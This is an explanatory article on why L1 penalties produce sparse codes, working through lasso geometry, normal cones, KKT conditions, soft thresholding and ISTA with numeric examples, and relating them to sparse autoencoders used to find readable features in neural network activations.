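# Why L1 penalties produce sparse features: the geometry of the taxicab ball and what it means for sparse autoencoders

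## Norms, sparse codes and the search for readable features

An L1 penalty adds a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of a model's coefficients to the error being minimised. The solution usually has many coefficients at exactly zero. Statisticians use the penalty to pick a few relevant variables out of many, and engineers use it to describe a sound or an image with a few building blocks. Since about 2022, researchers have also used it in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its output. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild a larger model's internal activity from a few active units at a time. The researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise.

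### Three measures of a vector

The L2 norm of a vector v with n entries is its ordinary Euclidean length, √(v₁² + … + vₙ²). Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. People also call this the taxicab norm, because it gives the distance a car drives on a grid of streets. The L0 of v is the number of its non-zero entries, and a vector is sparse when that number is small compared with n. L0 is not a norm, as Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman point out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, although many authors write "L0 norm". Doubling a vector should double its norm, but it doesn't change the number of non-zero entries.

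The vectors (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) both have an L2 norm (Euclidean length) of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.414. Among n-dimensional vectors of length 1, the L1 norm ranges from 1, when only one entry is non-zero, to √n, when all entries have the same magnitude. For vectors of equal length, a low L1 norm therefore tends to be a sign that the magnitude is concentrated in few entries. This does not hold when lengths differ. The vector (2, 0) has one non-zero entry and an L1 norm of 2, while (0.5, 0.5) has two and an L1 norm of 1. Because an L1 penalty favors small entries as well as few entries, it leads to shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of the non-zero coefficients.

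The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors whose norm is at most 1. The L2 ball is a disc in the plane and a solid sphere in three dimensions. The L1 ball is a diamond in the plane, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and an octahedron in three dimensions. In n dimensions it is called a cross-polytope and has 2n corners, two on each coordinate axis, so every corner is a vector with a single non-zero entry. L0 has no comparable ball because the vectors with at most one non-zero entry form the coordinate axes, which extend to infinity. The cross-polytope is the smallest convex shape (one without dents) that contains the parts of those axes within distance 1 of the origin.

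### Dictionaries, atoms and codes

In most applications, the vector that should be sparse holds the coefficients for building a data vector from a dictionary, which is a set of directions called atoms. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix D, the data vector x equals Dz, where the coefficient vector z is called the code of x. The support of the code is the set of its non-zero entries, which correspond to the atoms it uses.

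If there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions, and none is a combination of the others, each x has one code. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, studied the overcomplete case, with more atoms than dimensions, where x has infinitely many codes and somebody has to choose. A small example shows what depends on the choice. Let the dictionary hold three atoms in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), and let x be (0.707, 0.707). Here are three of the codes that rebuild x exactly:

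| Code | L0 | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| (0.354, 0.354, 0.5) | 3 | 1.207 | 0.707 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the possible codes, (0.354, 0.354, 0.5) has the smallest L2 norm, and it uses every atom in the dictionary. The code (0, 0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm and is also the sparsest. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale when they built a signal from a single atom in a dictionary of wavelet packets (short oscillating waveforms). The minimum-L2 code spread the signal over many atoms. Such a code tends to use nearly every atom that overlaps with the signal.

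### Why L1 stands in for L0

Real data contain noise, so it makes little sense to insist on an exact match. The usual approach is to trade error against sparsity, and to minimise

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ S(z)

over the code z. The first term is the reconstruction error, half the squared Euclidean distance between the data vector and its rebuilt version. S(z) is some measure of sparsity, and λ sets its weight. The one half only tidies the algebra, though leaving it out changes what a given λ means. When S is the L1 norm, a ceiling on the norm does the same job as a penalty: for every solution with ‖z‖₁ ≤ t there is a λ that yields the same solution, and the reverse also holds, as Tibshirani and Wasserman note. L0 lacks this equivalence. Some of the best codes with at most k atoms come out of the penalised problem for no value of λ.

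L0 is the direct choice for S because it counts the nonzero coefficients, but it is hard to optimize. Once the support is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients, but finding the support means searching among combinations, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 atoms out of 1,000. If the atoms are orthogonal and have unit length, it is enough to keep the largest coefficients. Nobody knows a fast method for dictionaries in general. That problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

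Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, credit Natarajan (1995) with proving that finding the sparsest code within a given error is NP-hard, and Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997) with proving the same for the best code of a given size. Nguyen and colleagues found gaps in the earlier arguments about the penalised version and supplied their own proof, for λ below 3 when the squared error has no factor of one half. The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a sparse coding problem. The puzzle gives a set of m elements and a collection of triplets of those elements, and asks whether some selection of triplets covers each element exactly once. Let each triplet be an atom with ones in three places, and let x be a vector of m ones. An exact cover exists precisely when the best code rebuilds x perfectly from m/3 atoms, so a method that always found that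 code quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly. Nguyen and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when the coefficients may not be negative, which is the case relevant to SAEs because their codes have no negative entries.

Matching pursuit is a greedy way around the difficulty. It picks the atom that correlates best with the signal, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats. It is fast, but it cannot undo an early mistake. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a sum of two sine waves with nearly equal frequencies, it first picked a frequency between them, and its later steps went to correcting that error.

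The other way is to replace L0 with an easier penalty. The family of penalties |z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … gives the L1 norm at p = 1 and the squared L2 norm at p = 2, and approaches the L0 count as p goes to 0. These penalties produce sparse solutions only if p ≤ 1 and are convex only if p ≥ 1, so p = 1 is the only value that gives both, as Tibshirani and Wasserman observe. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A downhill search on such a function can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one.)

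In practice, L1 is much easier to minimise than L0. Chen and colleagues wrote each coefficient as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimised the sum of all those numbers, which turns the noiseless L1 problem into a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. On 1990s hardware they could handle signals of 8,192 samples, for which the program had 212,992 variables. On a synthetic signal made of six atoms, their method identified all six, while matching pursuit confused the four that lay close together. Whether L1 and L0 lead to the same code depends on the dictionary, above all on how similar its atoms are, so one success does not show that they always will.

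### Why neurons are hard to read

For every input, a layer of a neural network produces a vector of activations, one number for each neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to understand the layer by examining its neurons one by one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

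A leading explanation is superposition. A feature here means a property that the model is thought to represent as a direction in activation space. In superposition, the model represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent five features whose directions point outwards like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. If the first neuron lines up with one feature, it responds to that feature with strength 1 and to each of the two neighbouring features with strength 0.31. Someone who watched only this neuron would conclude that it fires for three unrelated things.

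How can a network work with such an overcrowded space? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the calculation. Let feature i have the unit direction wᵢ and the current value aᵢ. Projecting the activation vector onto wᵢ yields

aᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ aⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is cross-talk from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with wᵢ. If only one of the five features in the example is active, any positive cross-talk is at most 0.31 times that feature's value, and a modest threshold removes it. If several are active together, their contributions can add up and obscure the signal. Superposition therefore causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier paper from Bricken and colleagues' group, found that small networks learn such arrangements in training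 when the useful features are sparse.

But superposition is not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues work through a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. They also trained models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with one active neuron at a time, and the neurons still did not become cleanly readable. So they chose to leave the network as it is and decompose its activations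 after training.

Separating a layer's features is a dictionary learning problem. If the layer holds more features than neurons, the feature directions form an overcomplete dictionary, and the features active on a given input form a sparse code. Bricken and colleagues write each activation vector as a fixed offset plus a sum of unit directions, each multiplied by a non-negative activation. Their language model had 512 neurons in the layer of interest, and the dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 directions, or atoms. Each input therefore gives 512 equations for 4,096 unknown activations, and we can hope for a unique solution only if we assume the code is sparse. The atoms are also unknown, so the minimisation has to run over both the dictionary and the codes of many inputs, in this case 8 billion activation vectors.

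An SAE computes the code with one layer of weights followed by a cut-off at zero, instead of running a separate optimisation for every input. One reason for this choice was scale. The other was a worry that classical methods might be strong enough to find features the network itself cannot use, since a network surely does not solve NP-hard problems each time it processes its activations.

The objective has terms for reconstruction error and sparsity but none for meaning, so this approach assumes that sparse features will be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Zhao adds that if two features always occur together in the data, optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity will not reliably separate them.

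### From the lasso to language models

The methods come from statistics. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996), Robert Tibshirani proposed least-squares regression with a limit on the L1 norm of the coefficients. Subset selection produces readable models by keeping only a few variables, but a small change in the data can lead it to keep quite different ones. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm, is more stable but drops no variables. Tibshirani wanted a method that was both readable and stable. On prostate cancer data with eight clinical measurements, the lasso kept three. Chen, Donoho and Saunders, in a paper first published in 1998, applied the same idea to signals and fixed overcomplete dictionaries, and called it basis pursuit. Olshausen and Field had already learned a dictionary from data in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties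 by learning a sparse code* (1996). They learned 192 atoms from 16 × 16 patches of nature photographs, and most of the atoms became small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. Their main run used log(1 + z²) as the sparsity cost, but they also tried others, including the L1 norm, and reported qualitatively similar results. After *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers applied this approach to neural network activations. Sharkey and colleagues explored using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and then Bricken and colleagues published SAEs for language models.

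A statistician using Tibshirani's lasso knows what each variable is and solves for the best coefficients exactly. In an SAE, the atoms change during training, a fast encoder approximates the code, and sparsity is a proxy for whether people can make sense of the result. Mathematicians can prove why lasso coefficients land on zero, how far the others shrink, and under what conditions the lasso selects the right variables. It is much less clear which of these results hold for SAEs.

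## Why the corners of the L1 ball give exact zeros

The reason the lasso sets coefficients to exactly zero is easiest to see when the L1 norm is a constraint, as in Robert Tibshirani's original formulation. In this form, the lasso picks the code z with the smallest reconstruction error ½‖x − Dz‖₂² within the L1 ball of radius t, where ‖z‖₁ ≤ t. The penalised form removes the constraint and adds λ‖z‖₁ to the reconstruction error.

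The constrained and penalized forms share their solutions, but Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that the matching values of t and λ depend on the data. For example, with two orthogonal atoms of length 1 and λ = 0.5, the data vector (3, 0) has the code (2.5, 0), which is the constrained solution for t = 2.5. The data vector (1.5, 0) has the code (1, 0), which is the constrained solution for t = 1. Training an SAE with a single λ therefore amounts to using a different L1 ball for each data vector.

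For a single problem the conversion is easy. Osborne, Presnell and Turlach (2000), in *On the LASSO and its Dual*, show that λ equals the largest absolute inner product between an atom and the residual x − Dz. For the prostate cancer data, they matched Tibshirani's limit of t = 0.8114 to λ = 17.892. If t is at least as large as the L1 norm of the least-squares code, the limit has no effect and λ is 0.

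### First contact

As before, the dictionary consists of two orthogonal atoms of length 1. Up to a constant, the reconstruction error is then half the squared distance from z to the target a = (a₁, a₂), the code that unconstrained least squares gives. Codes with equal error lie on a circle around the target. If the target lies outside the ball, the lasso solution is the point where a circle growing around the target first touches the ball. No allowed code lies inside that circle, so none has a smaller error. If the atoms are not orthogonal, the circles become ellipses, but the argument is the same.

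Tibshirani drew this picture for the diamond and for the disc of ridge regression. He noted that the contours will "sometimes" touch the diamond at a corner, where one coefficient is zero, and that the disc has no corners. This is now the classic explanation, but it doesn't show why first contact should happen at a corner noticeably often, when the diamond has only four corners and infinitely many other boundary points.

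The corners give exact zeros because very many targets share a corner as their point of contact. At a boundary point z of a convex set, an outward normal is a direction s with ⟨s, w − z⟩ ≤ 0 for every w in the set, so s makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from z to any other point in the set. The outward normals at z form the normal cone at z, which is a standard notion. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) uses it to analyse the recovery of sparse vectors.

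The point z of the ball is the closest to a target a exactly when a − z lies in the normal cone at z. Moving from z a fraction ε of the way to another point w of the ball changes half the squared distance to a by −ε⟨a − z, w − z⟩ plus a nonnegative term in ε². If the inner product is positive for some w, a short enough step towards w reduces the distance, so z is not the closest point. If it is zero or negative for every w, no step reduces the distance, so z is the closest point.

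The targets that land on z are therefore the points z + s, for all s in the normal cone. Each boundary point of a disc has a single outward direction, so its targets form one ray, and the same is true of a point on a diamond's edge away from the corners. A corner has a range of outward directions, so its targets fill a wedge.

For the corner (1, 0) of the unit diamond, every route inwards is a mix of the directions (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which run along the two adjoining edges. A normal (s₁, s₂) must satisfy −s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and −s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0, which together mean |s₂| ≤ s₁. This is a wedge with an opening of 90 degrees. The region of targets that land on (1, 0) is the same wedge with its tip at the corner:

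|a₂| ≤ a₁ − 1.

For a ball of radius t, the corner is (t, 0) and the condition becomes |a₂| ≤ a₁ − t.

The target (1.5, 0.2) meets the condition for the unit diamond, because 0.2 is less than 0.5, so it lands on (1, 0). The target's second coordinate could be anything between −0.5 and 0.5 without changing the solution. On the disc of radius 1, the same target lands on about (0.99, 0.13). The second coefficient is small there, but it would be zero only if a₂ were exactly 0. The target (1.2, 0.8) fails the condition for the diamond, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2. It lands at (0.7, 0.3), on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where neither coefficient is zero. So an L1 limit makes zeros common but doesn't guarantee them.

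How often a target lands on a corner depends on how far it lies outside the ball. The targets that land on one edge of the unit diamond form a strip of constant width, about 1.41, which is the length of the edge, while the wedges of targets that land on the corners widen with distance. If all directions are equally likely, a target at distance 2 from the origin lands on a corner 54% of the time, and a target at distance 10 does so 91% of the time. Tightening the limit t works like moving the target outwards. When t is 0.4 or less, even the target (1.2, 0.8) lands on the corner (t, 0).

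If the atoms overlap, the vector that must lie in the normal cone is Dᵀ(x − Dz), the direction in which the error falls fastest, instead of a − z. Tibshirani showed that with two atoms of equal length, the solution depends only on t and the least-squares coefficients, not on the correlation between the atoms, so (1.2, 0.8) still goes to (0.7, 0.3). Ridge solutions do change with the correlation.

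With three or more atoms, a lasso coefficient can have the opposite sign to its least-squares value. In *Geometric Approach and Closed Exact Formulae for the Lasso*, Dragović and Gajić (2024) followed the solution as t shrinks, for problems where least squares has a unique answer. The solution moves along connected straight segments from the least-squares code to the origin, and a coefficient that has reached zero can become non-zero again along the way.

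### Faces in higher dimensions

In n dimensions, the boundary of the L1 ball has flat faces of every dimension from 0 to n − 1. To pick out a face, choose k of the n axes and one end of each, positive or negative. The corners at those k ends span a point if k is 1, an edge if k is 2, a triangle if k is 3, and so on. A point inside the face is a mix of all k corners with positive weights, so it has exactly k non-zero entries, and their signs are the same throughout the face. There are (n choose k) ways to pick the axes and 2ᵏ ways to pick the ends, which makes

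2ᵏ × (n choose k)

faces with k corners. For n = 3 the formula gives 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 triangles, which are indeed the parts of an octahedron. Summed over all k, the count is 3ⁿ − 1, one face for each way of marking every coefficient as positive, negative or zero, except for all zeros.

Osborne and colleagues proved that the normal cone at a code with l zeros has dimension l + 1, so a code with k non-zeros has a cone of dimension n − k + 1. The code can also move in k − 1 directions within its face. These dimensions add up to n, so the targets that land on any face fill a region of full dimension. If the targets are random and spread over the whole space, every number of non-zeros from 1 to n has a positive probability. On a round ball, the normal cone at every point is a single ray, so the points with k non-zeros and their rays make up only k dimensions. When k is below n, a random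 target therefore has probability zero of landing on one of these points.

In larger problems, lasso solutions usually lie inside faces with several or many corners. The two-dimensional picture can mislead here because it suggests that solutions sit on corners, where only one coefficient is non-zero. In Tibshirani's analysis of the prostate data, the lasso kept three measurements, with coefficients of 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16, so the solution lies inside one of the 448 triangles on an eight-dimensional cross-polytope.

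The face has few corners only if the limit is tight enough. As a rough guide, Tibshirani suggests that setting the limit t to half the L1 norm of the least-squares solution is similar to finding the best subset with half the variables. In one of his simulations, 20 of 40 variables had no effect, and the lasso set about 14 coefficients to zero on average. Such a solution lies on a face with about 26 corners rather than at a single corner.

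### When a coefficient stays at zero

The penalised form leads to the same result through calculus. Normally one would set the derivative of the objective to zero, but |u| has no derivative at u = 0. The lecture notes *Convex analysis and optimization theory* stress that this case must be dealt with, since zeros are what users of the lasso want. This can be done with subgradients. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a straight line (in more dimensions, a plane) that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For |u|, the only subgradient is 1 when u is positive and −1 when u is negative. At u = 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

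A code minimises a convex objective exactly when zero is among the subgradients there. For the penalised lasso, this gives the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Write dⱼ for the j-th atom and r = x − Dz for the residual. Then z is a solution if and only if, for every j,

- ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ = λ when zⱼ > 0,
- ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ = −λ when zⱼ < 0,
- |⟨dⱼ, r⟩| ≤ λ when zⱼ = 0.

If the atoms are standardised variables, the inner product of an atom and the residual is proportional to their ordinary correlation. People often call it a correlation even when the atoms aren't standardised. A coefficient stays at zero while its atom's inner product with the residual is at most λ in absolute value.

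Suppose the correlation c is positive, and raise the coefficient from zero to a small δ. The error falls by about cδ, and the penalty rises by λδ. Both amounts are proportional to δ, so if c is below λ, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, however small the step. A squared penalty rises by only λδ², which is negligible next to cδ when δ is small enough, so any positive correlation, even 0.001, moves the coefficient off zero.

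The earlier examples fit these conditions with λ = 0.5. The target (1.5, 0.2) has the code (1, 0) and leaves a residual of (0.5, 0.2). The first correlation equals λ, and the second is below it. For (1.2, 0.8), the residual is (0.5, 0.5), so both correlations equal λ and both atoms can have non-zero coefficients.

Such ties arise as λ falls. If λ is at least as large as every atom's absolute correlation with x, the all-zero code meets the conditions. In ridge regression, by contrast, the coefficients only approach zero as λ grows, as Osborne and colleagues note. When λ falls just below the largest absolute correlation, the atom with that correlation gets a non-zero coefficient. As this coefficient grows, the atom's absolute correlation with the residual shrinks in step with λ, until a second atom ties with it and joins the support. The algorithm of Osborne and colleagues builds the support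 in a similar way, starting from zero, repeatedly adding the atom with the largest correlation, and dropping an atom if its coefficient returns to zero.

Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, state the condition for an arbitrary norm. The solution, scaled to norm 1, must lie on the face of the unit ball that reaches furthest in the direction of Dᵀr. On the cross-polytope, the corners of this face belong to the atoms tied for the largest absolute correlation, each with the sign of its correlation. Neither λ nor t fixes in advance how many atoms will tie, so Chancelier and colleagues study other norms, whose unit balls' extreme points have at most k non-zero entries, where the user chooses k.

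### A ceiling on the number of non-zeros

The KKT conditions also limit how many coefficients can be non-zero. Let the data have m dimensions and the dictionary n atoms, with n larger than m. If we reverse every atom that has a negative coefficient, all atoms with non-zero coefficients have the same inner product λ with the residual. Their tips therefore lie on one flat surface of dimension m − 1 that does not pass through the origin.

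*The lasso problem and uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2013) considers dictionaries whose atoms are in general position, which limits how many atoms such a surface can hold. General position means that, among the atoms and their negatives, no line contains more than two, no plane more than three, and no flat surface of dimension k more than k + 1, for every k below m. (Opposite pairs don't count.) A surface of dimension m − 1 therefore holds at most m atoms. For every x and every positive λ, the lasso code is unique and has at most m non-zero entries, or at most n if n is smaller than m.

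For a dictionary the size of Bricken and colleagues', with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, an exact lasso code would have at most 512 non-zeros, and so at least 3,584 zeros, for any positive λ, provided the atoms are in general position. A person could hardly interpret 512 active features on a single input, so useful sparsity depends on the size of λ. An SAE's encoder doesn't solve the lasso exactly, so its code can have more than 512 non-zeros.

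General position is a mild requirement. Ryan Tibshirani shows that random atoms with a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one, so it fails mainly with discrete data. In an example with 5 data dimensions and 10 atoms, he ran two algorithms on the same problem and obtained two different solutions, one with four non-zeros and the other with three. Someone using the lasso to select variables would have kept or dropped the fourth depending on the software. All solutions still rebuild the same vector and have the same L1 norm, and no atom has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. Osborne and colleagues had also shown that, if the rows of D are independent, at least one solution has no more than m non-zeros.

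The exact condition for uniqueness is weaker than general position. Schneider and Tardivel (2020), in *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation*, state it using the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, whose faces correspond to the possible sign patterns. A face's codimension is n minus its dimension. Every x has a unique lasso code exactly when the row space of D (all linear combinations of its rows) intersects no face whose codimension exceeds the rank of D.

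The smallest example has one data dimension and two atoms. If D = (1 1), the atoms are identical, and any division of the coefficient between them gives the same L1 penalty. The row space is the line through (1, 1), a corner of the square. That corner has codimension 2, which exceeds the rank of 1. If D = (1 2), the line passes through (0.5, 1) and misses the corners, so the code is unique. It uses only the longer atom, which produces the same output with half the coefficient. Schneider and Tardivel add that a dictionary always fails the condition if it has more atoms than dimensions and its entries are all 1 or −1.

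### Exponents above and below 1

The argument about small steps also explains why the penalty |z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … produces sparsity only when p ≤ 1. Moving a coefficient from zero to δ adds λδᵖ to the penalty term and lowers the reconstruction loss by about cδ. When p > 1, the reduction is larger than the added penalty for small enough δ, so a coefficient is zero only if its correlation is exactly zero. This holds even when p is barely above 1, although the coefficients can become tiny. In the orthogonal example, with λ = 0.5, a target coordinate of 0.2 gives a coefficient of 0.1 for p = 2, about 0.00004 for p = 1.1, and exactly 0 for p = 1.

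For p < 1, the penalty for a small enough step away from zero is always larger than the reduction in error, whatever the correlation. This favours sparsity more strongly than L1 does, but it also makes zero a local minimum for every coefficient. A downhill search that starts from the all-zero code would never leave it, even if large coefficients fit far better.

Tibshirani drew the corresponding regions for exponents from 4 down to 0.1. They go from a rounded square through the disc and the diamond to a star with inward-curving sides. This is where the two targets land when the limit is |z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ ≤ 1:

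| Exponent p | (1.5, 0.2) lands on | (1.2, 0.8) lands on | Region convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1.00, 0.20) | (0.94, 0.69) | Yes |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.13) | (0.83, 0.55) | Yes |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | Yes |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |

With p = 0.5, even the second target gets a zero, because the edge that contained (0.7, 0.3) now curves inward, leaving the corner as the point nearest the target.

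### The zeros depend on the axes

A corner produces zeros only if some of its own coordinates are zero. Limiting the largest absolute entry of a vector to 1 also gives a ball with corners, but in two dimensions it is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The target (1.5, 1.2) lands on (1, 1), whose entries are equal in magnitude and nonzero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend this ball for recovering vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1.

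The corners of the L1 ball yield zeros because they lie on the coordinate axes. Rotating the unit diamond by 45 degrees turns it into the set of codes whose two entries both lie between −0.707 and 0.707. The target (1.5, 0.2), which used to land on a corner, now lands on an edge, at (0.707, 0.2). The target (1.2, 0.8) lands on the corner (0.707, 0.707). Neither solution has a zero in the original coordinates, although the second would be (1, 0) in coordinates that rotate with the diamond. A disc, by contrast, stays the same when rotated. An L1 penalty therefore favors vectors that are sparse along particular axes, which someone has to choose.

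Once the axes are fixed, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that the cross-polytope is the best convex choice. The penalty should have the same value at each of the 2n unit vectors along the axes. If it is also convex, its unit ball must contain the cross-polytope. A larger ball with the same points on its boundary can only have narrower normal cones there, so fewer targets would land on those points. The same construction works for other building blocks. For example, using rank-one matrices instead of unit vectors on the axes gives a penalty that favours low-rank matrices.

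The L1 ball for a code z has one axis per atom, so the zeros appear in z, and the rebuilt vector Dz usually has none. In an SAE, the penalty on the code has no special connection to the layer's neurons. Rotating all activation vectors and all atoms together preserves the length of every residual and the L1 norm of every code, so a dictionary of directions that mix many neurons has the same loss as its rotated copy. If the atoms move relative to the data, as they do during training, the code for the same activation vector can have zeros in different places.

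## Soft thresholding: how one formula both selects and shrinks

With orthogonal atoms of length 1, the lasso splits into a separate problem for each coefficient, and each problem has an exact formula for its solution. Let a be the coefficient that least squares would give. The lasso coefficient is the number z that minimises

½(a − z)² + λ|z|.

Because |z| has no derivative at zero, Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, work through the cases separately:

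- For positive z, the derivative is z − a + λ. It equals zero at z = a − λ, which is positive only if a is greater than λ.
- For negative z, the derivative is z − a − λ. It equals zero at z = a + λ, which is negative only if a is less than −λ.
- If a lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at z = 0.

A single formula covers all the cases:

z = sign(a) × max(|a| − λ, 0).

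This is soft thresholding. It moves a towards zero by λ, and returns zero if that would take it past zero. (Daubechies and colleagues leave out the one half in front of the squared error, so their threshold is half the penalty weight.)

If the code may not contain negative numbers, as in an SAE, the case of negative z drops out and the formula becomes

z = max(a − λ, 0).

Any negative a now gives zero. This one-sided rule applies ReLU, the function max(u, 0) commonly used in neural networks, to a − λ.

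### One slope, two effects

For positive z, the penalty λ|z| has a constant slope of λ. As in the earlier argument about small steps, this slope keeps a coefficient at zero when a is below λ. It also shrinks the coefficient when a is larger. Increasing z lowers the total only until the error falls no faster than the penalty rises, which happens at z = a − λ. Because the slope is constant, even a very large coefficient loses the full λ.

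Two other rules show what happens without a constant slope. Hard thresholding leaves a unchanged if its absolute value exceeds the threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. The squared penalty ½λz² has slope λz, which vanishes at zero and grows with z. Its solution is a/(1 + λ), as Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) note in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*. With λ = 0.5, the rules treat three inputs as follows:

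| Rule | a = 3 | a = 1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard thresholding | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared penalty | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

If the squared penalty is λz² instead, as Tibshirani and Wasserman write it, the solution is a/(1 + 2λ) and the last entry becomes 0.1.

Hard thresholding is the solution for an L0 penalty, with a threshold that depends on the penalty's weight. *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) uses a penalty of ½λ² for each non-zero coefficient, which gives a threshold of λ. Dropping a coefficient adds ½a² to the error, so keeping it lowers the total only if |a| is greater than λ. A penalty of λ for each non-zero coefficient would put the threshold at √(2λ), which is 1 in this example.

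Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from the size of every surviving coefficient, so weak coefficients lose the largest share. An input of 3 loses a sixth of its value, 1 loses half, and 0.6 would lose five sixths. Two atoms with true strengths 3 and 1 therefore get coefficients in the ratio 5 to 1. The squared penalty shrinks every input by a third, so it preserves their ratios.

### Shrinkage when atoms overlap

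For atoms that are not orthogonal, the loss is no longer λ for each coefficient. Let A be the support of the lasso code, D_A the matrix of its atoms, and s the list of the signs of its coefficients. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that, when the solution is unique, the non-zero coefficients equal the least-squares coefficients on the same support minus

λ(D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹s.

When two unit atoms have inner product 0.6, each coefficient shrinks by λ/1.6 if both coefficients are positive and by λ/0.4, four times as much, if they have opposite signs.

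With three atoms, a coefficient can even grow. Suppose two orthogonal unit atoms each have an inner product of 0.6 with a third, and least squares gives all three a coefficient of 3. For λ = 0.5, the lasso coefficients are 2.29, 2.29 and 3.36. Raising the third coefficient by 0.1 makes up for a reduction of about 0.06 in each of the other two, so the L1 norm falls. Tibshirani and Wasserman prove that the lasso code always has a smaller L1 norm than the least-squares code on the same support, even when individual coefficients grow.

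### Iterative soft thresholding

The formula for the shrinkage only helps once we know the support and the signs. To find them, one can turn the problem with overlapping atoms into a series of problems with separate coefficients. Daubechies and colleagues do this by adding an extra term to the objective. In the convention with one half, and with z⁰ as the current code, the term is

½L‖z − z⁰‖₂² − ½‖D(z − z⁰)‖₂².

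Here L is larger than the greatest factor by which D can stretch the squared length of a code. The term is then zero at z⁰ and positive everywhere else. It also cancels the products of different coefficients, so soft thresholding can minimise the new objective one coefficient at a time. The new objective equals the old one at z⁰ and is higher elsewhere, so its minimiser can't be worse than z⁰ on the old objective.

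The resulting algorithm is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It starts from any code z and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz.
2. Add ⟨dⱼ, r⟩/L to each coefficient zⱼ.
3. Soft-threshold every coefficient by λ/L.

With atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input x = (2, 0) is twice the first atom. For λ = 0.5 and L = 2, ISTA starts from the all-zero code and produces (0.75, 0.35), (1.02, 0.30), (1.17, 0.19), (1.28, 0.10), (1.36, 0.01) and (1.43, 0) in its first six steps. The second atom gets a coefficient at first because it overlaps with x. As the first coefficient grows, it accounts for more of x, and the second atom's correlation with the residual falls. At the sixth step the threshold sets the second coefficient to zero, and the code then approaches the lasso solution (1.5, 0). Soft-thresholding the atoms' correlations with x once would give (1.5, 0.7),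 which wrongly includes the second atom.

ISTA stops changing the code exactly when the KKT conditions hold. Daubechies and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges from any starting point. According to Bach and colleagues, the gap between the current and the best objective value after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t, and FISTA, an accelerated version, improves this bound to 1/t². Other solvers also use soft thresholding. The method in *Solving the Elastic Net and Lasso Regression Problems* (Gallier and Quaintance, 2025) alternates between solving a linear system and soft-thresholding the result.

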